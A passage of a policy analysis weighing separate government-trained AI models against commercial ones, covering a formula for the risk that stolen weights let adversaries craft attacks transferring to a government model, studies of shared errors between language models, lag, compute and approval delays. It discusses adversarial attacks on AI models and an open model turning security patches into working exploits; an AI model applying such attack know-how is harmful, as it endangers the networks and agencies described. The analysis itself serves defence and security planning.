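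The small size of South Korea's programme is an even bigger problem for their argument. The ministry gives each team about 1,000 chips, a hundredth of the number in the cluster Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The companies may have more chips of their own, so this comparison may somewhat understate their computing power, but a score about three-quarters as high as the leader's is still impressive for a programme of that size. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a determined state can always build last year's model, but South Korea seems to be doing slightly better than that.

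It has not caught up, though. Motif 3's score in August was still four points below GPT-5.2's score in January, assuming the index stayed comparable. The gap with the leaders shrank by three points in seven months. At that rate it would close in about three more years, but this is a guess from two data points, and the leaders might speed up. A general index can also hide larger gaps in particular skills, as Kimi K3's cyber results suggest.

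The Korean programme still depends on Washington. Its teams train on Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department, which wrote the June letter, also decides who may import them. Without new chips, Korea could keep running its existing models but would struggle to train better ones. Upstage has worked with the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI, and that work may eventually reduce the programme's reliance on Nvidia.

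The Korean government still seems to be looking for a way to get a top-tier model. Ryu said officials were discussing a new kind of support for this, beyond the present scheme. Han reports that the government sees limits in spreading its support across competing teams and is considering a reorganisation around frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore look right, at least for now, about the pace of the leaders, but they look too pessimistic about how good a second-rank national model can be.

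### Pooling money and computers

Countries that can't afford a frontier model alone might be able to afford one together. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, including money for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. One such site would match the frontier cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski describe and have a hundred times as many chips as a Korean team gets from its ministry. Judging by chips alone, Europe could plausibly train a 2026-class model if it devoted a whole site to it.

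The chips would still come from abroad, and European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity. The computing power needed to compete at the frontier also keeps growing, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has some 550,000 chips. A consortium has to agree on what to train, which is harder for 27 governments than for one company, particularly if each wants its own language and firms to benefit.

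India has joined a smaller project, a supercomputer with money from the United Arab Emirates and chips from the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski see it as a workable middle path for countries that can't pay alone. The arrangement shares the costs but gives two foreign governments some influence over the machine.

None of these projects would produce weights that only governments may use. A group of allies could in principle train such a model together, perhaps with the federated training that the American weapons laboratories used for Chandler. But a country hosting the finished model could cut off the others, so each member would presumably want its own copy, and a group of ten would then have ten sets of weights to guard.

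## Does a separate model protect a government when a public one is stolen?

A separate model partly protects a government when someone steals the public one, but it also gives spies a second set of weights to steal. Whether the government is safer overall depends on how well it guards its own weights and how similar the two models are. Language models from different makers share many of their mistakes, so developing a model separately provides less protection than one might expect.

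### A formula for exposure

Let *p* be the chance that an adversary steals the public model's weights in a given year, and *q* the chance that it steals the government model's. Let *t*, the attack transfer, be the chance that an attack prepared on the public model also works on the government's.

The adversary has two routes. It can steal the government's weights and study them directly, which happens with probability *q*. If it doesn't manage that, it can steal the public model and hope that what it learns carries over. If the two thefts are independent, the second route adds (1 − *q*) × *p* × *t*, so:

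exposure = *q* + (1 − *q*)*pt*

Exposure here means the yearly chance that the adversary gets an attack that works on the government's model. The formula assumes that anyone with the exact weights will find one. A government that uses the public service has no weights of its own to lose, so its exposure is *p*. For a hosted copy, *t* = 1.

The true values of *p* and *q* are not public. The table uses invented numbers, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, to show how the formula behaves.

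| What the government uses | Attack transfer, *t* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | does not apply | 0.200 |
| Hosted copy | 1 | 0.280 |
| Separate model, very similar to the public one | 0.8 | 0.244 |
| Separate model, fairly different | 0.3 | 0.154 |
| Separate model with no weaknesses in common | 0 | 0.100 |

At *t* = 0.3, for example, the sum is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.154. The hosted copy does worst because its weights are stored in two places.

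With these numbers, a separate model is better than the public service only if *t* is below about 0.56. The general break-even point is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*)), which is very sensitive to *q*. If the government guards its weights well enough to reduce *q* to 0.02, a separate model is better for any *t* below about 0.92. If *q* is 0.15, *t* has to be below about 0.29. If the government's weights are as likely to be stolen as the company's, a separate model is not better at any value of *t*.

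Secret work changes the comparison, because an agency can't send secret documents to the public service. It has to choose between a hosted copy and a separate model on the same machines, and if *q* stays the same, the separate model is less exposed whenever *t* is below 1. But *q* may rise, because spies who could have taken the agency's model from the company now have to take it from the government. At *t* = 0.3, *q* would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.23 before the separate model was as exposed as the hosted copy had been.

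The risk also grows the longer an agency keeps the same weights. Over five years, a yearly exposure of 0.154 gives a 57 per cent chance of being exposed at least once, compared with 81 per cent for the hosted copy. Replacing the model more often would help only if attacks on the old version did not transfer to the new one.

### What the formula leaves out

An attacker also has to get the attack to the model. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which summarises a US government taxonomy of attacks on AI, lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately. Stolen weights provide knowledge but not a way into a classified network.

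Suppose an adversary has a one in ten chance (another invented number) of getting its input to a model on a closed network. The hosted copy's exposure falls from 0.28 to 0.028, and that of the fairly different separate model falls from 0.154 to about 0.015. The public service, which anyone can reach, stays at 0.2. The hosted copy is now much safer than the public service, and the closed network provides most of the protection. The separate model's advantage over the hosted copy shrinks from about 13 percentage points to just over one. But no network can keep everything out, because an intelligence agency uses its model to read material from outside.

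The formula also assumes a single attack, but someone with a stolen model has time to prepare many. If each of 20 attacks had a 10 per cent chance of carrying over, and the chances were independent, at least one would work 88 per cent of the time. The chances wouldn't be independent, because attacks that rely on the same weakness succeed or fail together, and a closed network might not allow 20 tries. Even so, *t* for a patient adversary could be much higher than the chance of any one attack carrying over.

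Exposure also doesn't measure how much would fail at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), summarising earlier research on "algorithmic monoculture", notes that when many institutions use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated. An adversary could use one attack on ministries, banks and power companies on the same day. A separate model might let the government keep working while the companies recovered. But if every department moved to the same government model, they would still fail together. Spreading the work across models from several companies would also limit the damage, without the need to train a new one.

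Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about everyone using one algorithm. They find that some common objections fail and the others are not decisive. But they are writing about decisions such as hiring and lending, which is a different kind of problem from a foreign intelligence service saving a flaw in a shared model to exploit in every office at once.

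### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Attacks prepared on one AI model can also work on others, but outsiders cannot measure how often such attacks would work on a classified model. The closest public evidence is how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Two models that often give the same wrong answers have probably learned similar things, and an adversary who studies one will learn something about the other.

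Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This measure keeps two accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

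| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The newer *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement on its subject, with models that got a question wrong picking the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, below the best single model's 91 per cent, even though almost every question was answered correctly by at least one of them.

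Whether two models come from the same company seems to have little effect on how much they agree. On Helm, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested models as judges of Korean customer-support conversations and found that two models from one provider agreed about as much as two from different providers.

Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models gave the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. If that holds for a government's model, making it more accurate would tend to make its mistakes more like those of the commercial models.

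Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for chance. The simple version of it is:

*k* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that each get 90 per cent of questions right would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agreed on 91 per cent, *k* would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to every option.

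Models may also be growing more alike. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of a text. Two models from 2024 had an average agreement score of 0.056, and two from 2026 had 0.178. This is only indirect support, because picking sentences is a matter of judgement rather than error.

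Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and recorded which tests each program failed. Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Perhaps weaker models all make the same simple programming mistakes. The models' failures still overlapped far more than chance would predict, and the overlap was greater on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for a government because an adversary looking for weaknesses would probably try unusual inputs first.

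### How much a different model helps

Using a different model considerably reduces the overlap. The table below compares the error correlation between repeated answers from one model with the correlation between different models. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always err together. The first two rows come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which small models made rough numerical estimates. The third comes from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint from a company.

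| Test | Same model, asked again | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates, first set | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Numerical estimates, set with the lowest correlations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Exam questions, models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The correlation falls by a third to a half. Chen also tested 15 current models on a hard set of exam questions. The correlation was 0.40 for two models from the same maker and 0.38 for two from different makers.

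A correlation can be converted into a figure closer to *t*, the chance that the second model fails where the first one did. If both models get a share *a* of questions wrong and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that the second gets a question wrong when the first did is *a* + *r*(1 − *a*). With *r* = 0.38 and an assumed error rate of 20 per cent, this is about 0.5. Putting *t* = 0.5 into the exposure formula gives 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the public service and 0.28 for the hosted copy. A separate model would therefore barely reduce exposure relative to the public service, but would clearly reduce it relative to the hosted copy.

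*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how much of the apparent resemblance between models is real. Two models that get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will look alike even if they have nothing else in common. Jo and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical method from psychological testing that estimates each question's difficulty. After the adjustment, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

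Jo and colleagues' second experiment suggests the opposite. When they applied the method only to OpenAI's models, it detected almost no resemblance, because it treated mistakes that all the models shared as a sign that the questions were hard. The resemblance reappeared as they added models from other companies. If all of today's models have the same blind spot, this method could miss it.

An input that defeats every model will defeat the government's model too, whatever the reason. But an adversary could find that input by querying any public model, without stealing one. Theft is most useful for finding faults peculiar to the stolen model, which are the least likely to carry over to the government's model. The value of *t* that matters after a theft may therefore be lower than the 0.5 calculated from ordinary mistakes.

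### Where the resemblance comes from

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that systems built from the same pre-trained parts or the same data tend to fail on the same cases. The clearest example is models that share a base model. Kim and colleagues compared two related Meta models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B, and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. Further training had given Llama 3.2 90B the ability to read images but left the mistakes almost unchanged.

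Two apparently unrelated models can be just as close. When Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A government that buys a model as an independent alternative would do well to run this test before relying on its independence.

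Overlapping training data is harder to avoid than a shared base. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four families of models, when asked about 300 writing systems, all erred in nearly the same directions. Their makers and methods differed, but they had all learned from the same web. Grogan, who calls this text a shared commons, predicts that classified AI will use different data. That seems only partly right, because a general-purpose model still has to learn language and ordinary facts. A weapons laboratory would probably start with public text, as Argonne did for AuroraGPT, before adding any secrets.

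Models with the same architecture also tend to make the same errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs that shared a base architecture agreed about eight percentage points more often when both were wrong. Shared ancestry may explain some of this, because developers often make new models by retraining an open one, which keeps its architecture. If so, a government laboratory could use a standard architecture for its own base model without losing much isolation.

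Distilling a government model from a commercial one would link the two more directly, because the government model would learn to reproduce the commercial model's wrong answers along with its right ones.

Two systems can also share the software that runs them. The weapons laboratories trained Chandler with programs from Nvidia and Meta that commercial developers can use too. A flaw in such software could affect both a public model and a government one, even if their weights were very different, and an adversary could look for the flaw without stealing either model.

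Some failures come from the task itself. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. AI coding agents, using models from several companies, wrote 48 working versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that would contain them. An ambiguity in the written instructions caused some of the other failures, and replacing the model would not have removed it.

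The overlap varied widely between pairs. Among pairs from different agents where both programs had failures to compare, 55 per cent failed on exactly the same cases and 32 per cent had no positive overlap. A separate government model might likewise be fully vulnerable to one attack and immune to another, so an average value of *t* could mislead officials about both attacks.

Partial independence still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. A government could get a similar benefit by running its own model alongside a commercial one and having staff review the cases where the two disagree. That would catch an attack that worked on only one of them.

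### What shared mistakes do not show about attacks

Error agreement could overstate or understate *t*, because the questions in these tests weren't designed to exploit a particular model, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that make one fail. The attacker can find a weakness so specific that the input works on no other model, or a general weakness that carries over to other models more often than ordinary mistakes do.

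Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got six of 46 science questions wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same answer and the official key listed another, so the key may be wrong. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain most of the agreement, though. When *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* removed the 5.5 per cent of its questions with suspect answers, the models' average error per question changed by only about 5 per cent.

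Chen gave 79 science questions to a large group of models, first as multiple choice and then as questions requiring written answers. At least one model got each question right in the multiple-choice version, but every model got the same ten wrong when it had to write its own answers. Government staff mostly ask for written answers, so multiple-choice tests may miss some of the failures their models share.

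These results are more useful for ranking the arrangements than for estimating how much protection each one gives. A government model with the same weights as the stolen public model shares all of its weaknesses, and an adapted copy probably keeps most of them. A model with its own base training shares fewer, whether a government or a company trains it.

### What each arrangement offers

The public commercial service offers no isolation, but it does spare the government from having to guard a second set of weights.

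When a government hosts its own copy of a public model, only the closed network protects that copy. Keeping an older version after the company updates the public one helps very little, because the older version was once public too and a thief may have stolen it then.

The Llama comparison suggests that *t* is close to 1 for an adapted copy unless the further training is extensive. If the parent is an open-weight model, *p* is effectively 1, and the exposure is 0.82 when *t* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1. An agency that adapted Genesis-Science-1 after its release would be in this position.

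If the maker matters as little as these studies suggest, a company could train a reserved model that differed from its public one almost as much as a competitor's would, provided it didn't distill the public model. Storage is the bigger problem. If a single break-in at the company takes both sets of weights, the exposure is at least *p* whatever the value of *t*, and the government has paid for a second model that is no better isolated than the public service. The contract would need to require separate storage, and preferably separate staff.

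A government that trains its own model can avoid having a company store it, but the model probably won't differ from commercial models much more than a well-separated reserved model would. Only a narrow model, such as one trained purely on simulations, could have a *t* near zero. For a general-purpose model, if *t* is 0.5 and *p* and *q* are as before, halving either *t* or *q* would cut the exposure from 0.19 to 0.145. Governments have experience guarding secrets, but nobody has yet shown how to halve *t* in a model that also has to be good at general work.

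## How far behind the best commercial models would a government model be?

If the US government started training its own general-purpose model today, the finished model would probably be at least a year behind the best commercial models. It would fall further behind before staff could use it on secret work. No government has tried this at full scale, so this estimate is based on how far other developers trail the leaders and on the chips, people and data that a government has. A reserved model could be much closer to the best commercial models, because the company building it would use its own staff and methods.

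### Measuring lag

The simplest way to measure a model's lag is to find when another model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an online chart, measures lag this way. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. The best proprietary model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

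How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Another Epoch AI analysis put the pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At 14 or 15 points a year, a four-month lag is equivalent to about 5 points.

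Another measure is the length of task a model can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. If the length doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so a model a year behind can finish tasks only an eighth as long as the leader's, such as a 2-hour job instead of a 16-hour one. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, puts recent growth slightly higher, at about tenfold a year, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, at which rate the leader's tasks would be only 3.3 times as long as those of a model a year behind.

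| Lag | Points behind, at 14 a year | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of (doubling every four months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 2 |
| 7 months | 8 | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 14 | 8 |
| 16 months | 19 | 16 |
| 24 months | 28 | 64 |

These conversions are averages, and the best available score rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 151 on Epoch's scale on its release on 20 April 2026. A closed model had first passed that score five months earlier, and by the time Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was 7.5 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to almost 11 points, although Kimi K2.6 was still five months behind. Staff using a lagging model would notice the gap in score more than the time lag.

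Each month of lag may also leave a government model further behind than it once did. After studying Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the whole frontier sped up that much, a model a year behind would trail by about 27 points instead of 14.

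METR is unsure of the figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

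### How far other developers trail

The best open-weight models are the usual point of comparison for a developer outside the leading group. Epoch AI found in May that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, more than the 5 points that four months of steady progress would produce.

The lag is longer for some skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. It gave them 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each, and simulated company networks to break into. Overall, they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns that the result does not extend to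 other skills or predict whether open models will match the latest closed ones.

Newer figures are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind. The lag was about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

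A government project probably wouldn't do as well as this. The open-weight figure reflects whichever of several competing companies is ahead at the time, whereas a government laboratory would be a single entrant. The companies can also train on the outputs of closed models, which a government would have to avoid if it wanted its model to be different from those models. And they can release a model without waiting for a security review.

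Other developers have done worse. The table below applies the method from the chart to Epoch's scores.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI, US | July 2026 | 153.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 7 months |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines, US | July 2026 | 150.2 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 9 months |
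| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | June 2026 | 143.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 14 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 months |

Each score has a margin of error of a few points, so the estimated lags could be off by several months. Nemotron's lag could be anywhere from 14 to 18 months.

Nvidia is the most useful comparison for a government. It makes the chips that almost everyone else is waiting to buy, pays very well and has years of experience in training models, yet it was still more than a year behind the best commercial models. Nvidia may not be trying to lead, since it earns its money by selling chips to the companies that are. But a national laboratory would start with less than Nvidia has, which is the main reason to expect a lag of at least a year.

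### Computing power

The Department of Energy has far more computing power than the small size of its own models suggests. According to a Genesis Mission presentation from the department, its supercomputers provide more than 4 zettaFLOPs (4 × 10²¹ low-precision arithmetic operations a second) "at only ~230mw of power".

Suppose the department wanted to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025, though Epoch labels the figure speculative. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so assume that training achieves 30 per cent of the rated speed:

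time = 5 × 10²⁶ / (0.3 × 4 × 10²¹) ≈ 420,000 seconds, or about 5 days

Nobody could achieve this in practice, because the rating is for arithmetic on very short numbers, which suits running a finished model better than training one. The figure looks high even for such low-precision arithmetic. Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster of 100,000 chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts, so 230 megawatts would power roughly 130,000 to 180,000 chips. Each would need to do 22 to 31 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations a second) to reach the total. Nvidia's B200, the chip that South Korea's teams use, does at most about 20 petaFLOPs by the most favorable count, and little more than 2 at the 16-bit precision common in training. The total therefore probably relies on chips newer than the B200, and it is reasonable to assume that only a tenth of it is usable for training.

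The department couldn't give every machine to one project either, because its weapons programme and hundreds of Genesis research teams need them too. If the model got a fifth of the fleet, the sum becomes:

time = 5 × 10²⁶ / (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 4 × 10²¹) ≈ 21 million seconds, or about 8 months

Eight months is a long time to train one model. Engineers settle most of the design before training starts, so the model's methods would already be eight months old when training ended.

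Even this treats the fleet as a single computer, but it is a collection of machines at several laboratories. They use chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and some are on classified networks. The department doesn't name the machines in its presentation or say how many are running. Aurora, El Capitan and Venado are in use, and the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory is contributing two new systems, Discovery and Lux. Laboratories can train one model across several sites, as they did with Chandler, but sending the weights between sites would slow a very large run, so the department would probably have to reserve most of one big machine.

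The companies have more electrical power for computing, concentrated in one place. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, four times the Department of Energy's whole computing fleet. A company can also devote most of its chips to AI, while the department also needs its computers to simulate nuclear weapons and the climate.

Still, a lack of computing power would not keep a government a year behind. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a ninetieth as many as Grok 4, and it scored slightly higher. On the pessimistic assumptions above, the department could repeat that run in under three days. These estimates leave out the failed runs and smaller experiments that come before a successful run, and Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient (GPT-5, released a month after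 it, scored higher with perhaps an eighth of the computing). Even so, matching an existing model takes much less computing than building the first model that capable.

Computing power would matter much more to a government that wanted to lead. On the same pessimistic assumptions, a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take more than six years.

The department's record suggests that a lack of computing hardware is not the obstacle. Argonne already had a machine that could have trained a far larger model than AuroraGPT-7B, which took about a six-thousandth of the computing estimated for Grok 4. AuroraGPT-7B has the same number of parameters as Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, and trained on the same number of tokens. Llama 2 7B scores 98 on Epoch's scale. AuroraGPT-7B has no score, though its scientific training text may have made it better at science.

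### People and know-how

The Department of Energy can call on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists for the Genesis Mission, including some from companies. Few of them have trained a large language model. Most people who have trained frontier models work for a handful of companies, which pay them several times what a government can.

The pay gap is slightly less of a problem at the national laboratories than in the civil service. Contractors employ most of the laboratories' staff, so the federal pay cap that the Federation of American Scientists worries about doesn't directly apply to those employees. The laboratories still can't offer shares in a company that is about to go public.

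Security clearances further shrink the pool of available researchers. An American clearance normally requires citizenship, and many researchers at American AI companies are citizens of other countries. The export order of June 2026 illustrated the problem on a small scale because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A government could let uncleared staff train the base model on public text and reserve the later stages for cleared staff. That would ease the shortage but give many more people access to the weights from which the secret model was made.

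Much of what the project would need to know is also unpublished. Before the November report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A government laboratory would have to rediscover the unpublished methods, hire people who knew them or persuade a company to share them. Hiring is probably the quickest, although former employees may have signed nondisclosure agreements.

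Government researchers would also have weaker AI tools. They would work with public models, or older ones if they were on a classified network, while Anthropic's staff use models that nobody else has, including three whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. METR estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from using AI in its own research. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if the true figure is much lower, the government's lag could grow from one generation to the next.

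But human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so a small group of excellent people might do well. Moonshot and Thinking Machines are far smaller than the leading American companies, and both have done better than Nvidia.

### Data and feedback

A government has no special difficulty getting public text, but it would need a lot. According to a 2025 analysis on Epoch AI's site, the amount of training data per parameter in open-weight models has more than tripled every year since 2022. Recent models trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as an influential 2022 study recommended. The newer and smaller of Argonne's two AuroraGPT models has two billion parameters and trained on seven trillion tokens. That was plenty for its size, but a model hundreds of times larger would need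 more text than Argonne has used so far.

Customer feedback is harder to replace. When millions of people use a model for work, the company learns which requests the model handles badly and can collect or commission examples to fix those failures. An unclassified government model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform could also get useful feedback if the department let the model's developers study the conversations. A model for nuclear weapons designers might have only a few thousand users, and its developers could not send failed answers to outside contractors for correction.

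Feedback from users may matter less than it once did. Epoch AI links the faster progress since 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. Software can check many of those answers without user feedback. The national laboratories own simulators, experimental data and decades of worked problems, so they may be well placed to build such training for physics or materials science. That training would make a government model better at the laboratories' subjects but wouldn't help it much with writing reports or reading contracts.

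Distillation would be the quickest way to make up for a lack of both data and know-how, but it would make the model less isolated and may not transfer every skill. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but is far behind the leading American models at hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be a reason.

### Approval delays

A finished model can't be used on a classified network until officials approve it. OpenAI released o3 to paying customers on 16 April 2025, and Los Alamos had it running on Venado by August, so the wait was at most about four months. That was fast for government computing. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and it scored 3 points higher than o3 on Epoch's scale, so the laboratories' new model was already out of date the month NNSA announced it.

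The Pentagon has been slower. Reuters reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had agreed to provide ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work, and the service went live more than six months later, on 31 August. Moving classified work off Claude also took more than six months, even though the department's leaders badly wanted to stop using it.

The Department of Energy has tried to shorten the wait for unclassified science. The "Model Access Gateway" on its Genesis platform lets researchers choose a commercial model and start using it immediately. In a demonstration video described in FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the department promised "No waiting on procurement." It also plans to host frontier-scale models for its laboratories itself, so it evidently doesn't expect its scientists to wait for government-built ones.

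A government-trained model might get through approval faster than a commercial one. Its builders could work in a facility that already had security approval, and testers could examine early versions during training. But it would still need testing, and the thorough testing Khlaaf wants would take longer than current reviews, whoever built the model.

Approval time adds to any lag that already exists, and so does the model's age:

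lag in use = lag when training ends + approval delay + time in service

Suppose a government-trained model is 12 months behind the best commercial model when training ends, waits 4 months for approval and stays in service for a year. It would be 16 months behind on its first day and 28 months behind on its last. A hosted copy of the best commercial model, with the same wait but replaced every six months, would be between 4 and 10 months behind. On Epoch's scale, the government's model would trail by about 19 to 33 points and the hosted copy by about 5 to 12.

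A company could keep a reserved model much closer to the hosted copy by training it alongside each new public one. But it would have to give the government's model the same chips and people, and competition would tempt it not to.

### Does the lag matter?

A lag matters most in cyber defence. AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers can download something similar. If government staff had to use a model a year behind, they would lose that time and would be defending their networks with a weaker model than criminals could download for free.

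Epoch AI researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders need a model that can find such flaws before attackers do.

The disadvantage of a given lag also changes suddenly. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An agency whose model was three months behind would have given up little cyber ability in March but a great deal in May.

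People who favour separate models can reply that many government tasks don't need the best model. AISI's tests provide good evidence for this. Some of the hacking problems were easy enough that both GLM-5.2 and the stronger, closed model Opus 4.6 solved them every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per problem, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An office that sorts letters or summarises meetings may already get no benefit from using the stronger model.

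Secret data, the Chandler team's reason for training its own model, can make up for some of the lag, because a weaker model with the right documents will outperform a stronger one without them. But a hosted frontier model could be given the same documents. It would probably do better on tasks that require long chains of reasoning, though the difference might be too small to notice on tasks that only involve finding the right page.

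The reply is strongest for narrow models that use little language. A model that predicts how plutonium ages isn't a year behind Claude in any useful sense, because Claude wasn't built for that job. The plutonium model's accuracy depends on the laboratories' measurements and simulations, which no company has.

A lagging model might even be slightly better protected if a public model were stolen. Kim and colleagues found that less accurate models were less likely to give the same wrong answers as others. But they share fewer mistakes only because they make more of their own, so for most purposes the lower accuracy outweighs this benefit.

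Whether a government model's isolation is worth its lag behind commercial models depends on the job. An analyst hunting for intruders in a network needs the newest model available, and the risk that an adversary has studied it may be worth taking. An analyst summarising thousands of intercepted messages can tolerate an older model, but has more to fear from an adversary who knows the model well, because the adversary can write some of the messages the model reads.

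## What would it cost to build one and keep it current?

A government that wanted to train models close to the frontier would probably have to spend billions of dollars a year, and more with each new model. The final training run is a small part of the cost. The government would also pay for the experiments that come before it, for machines and electricity, and for running the model once staff start using it.

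### What a frontier developer pays

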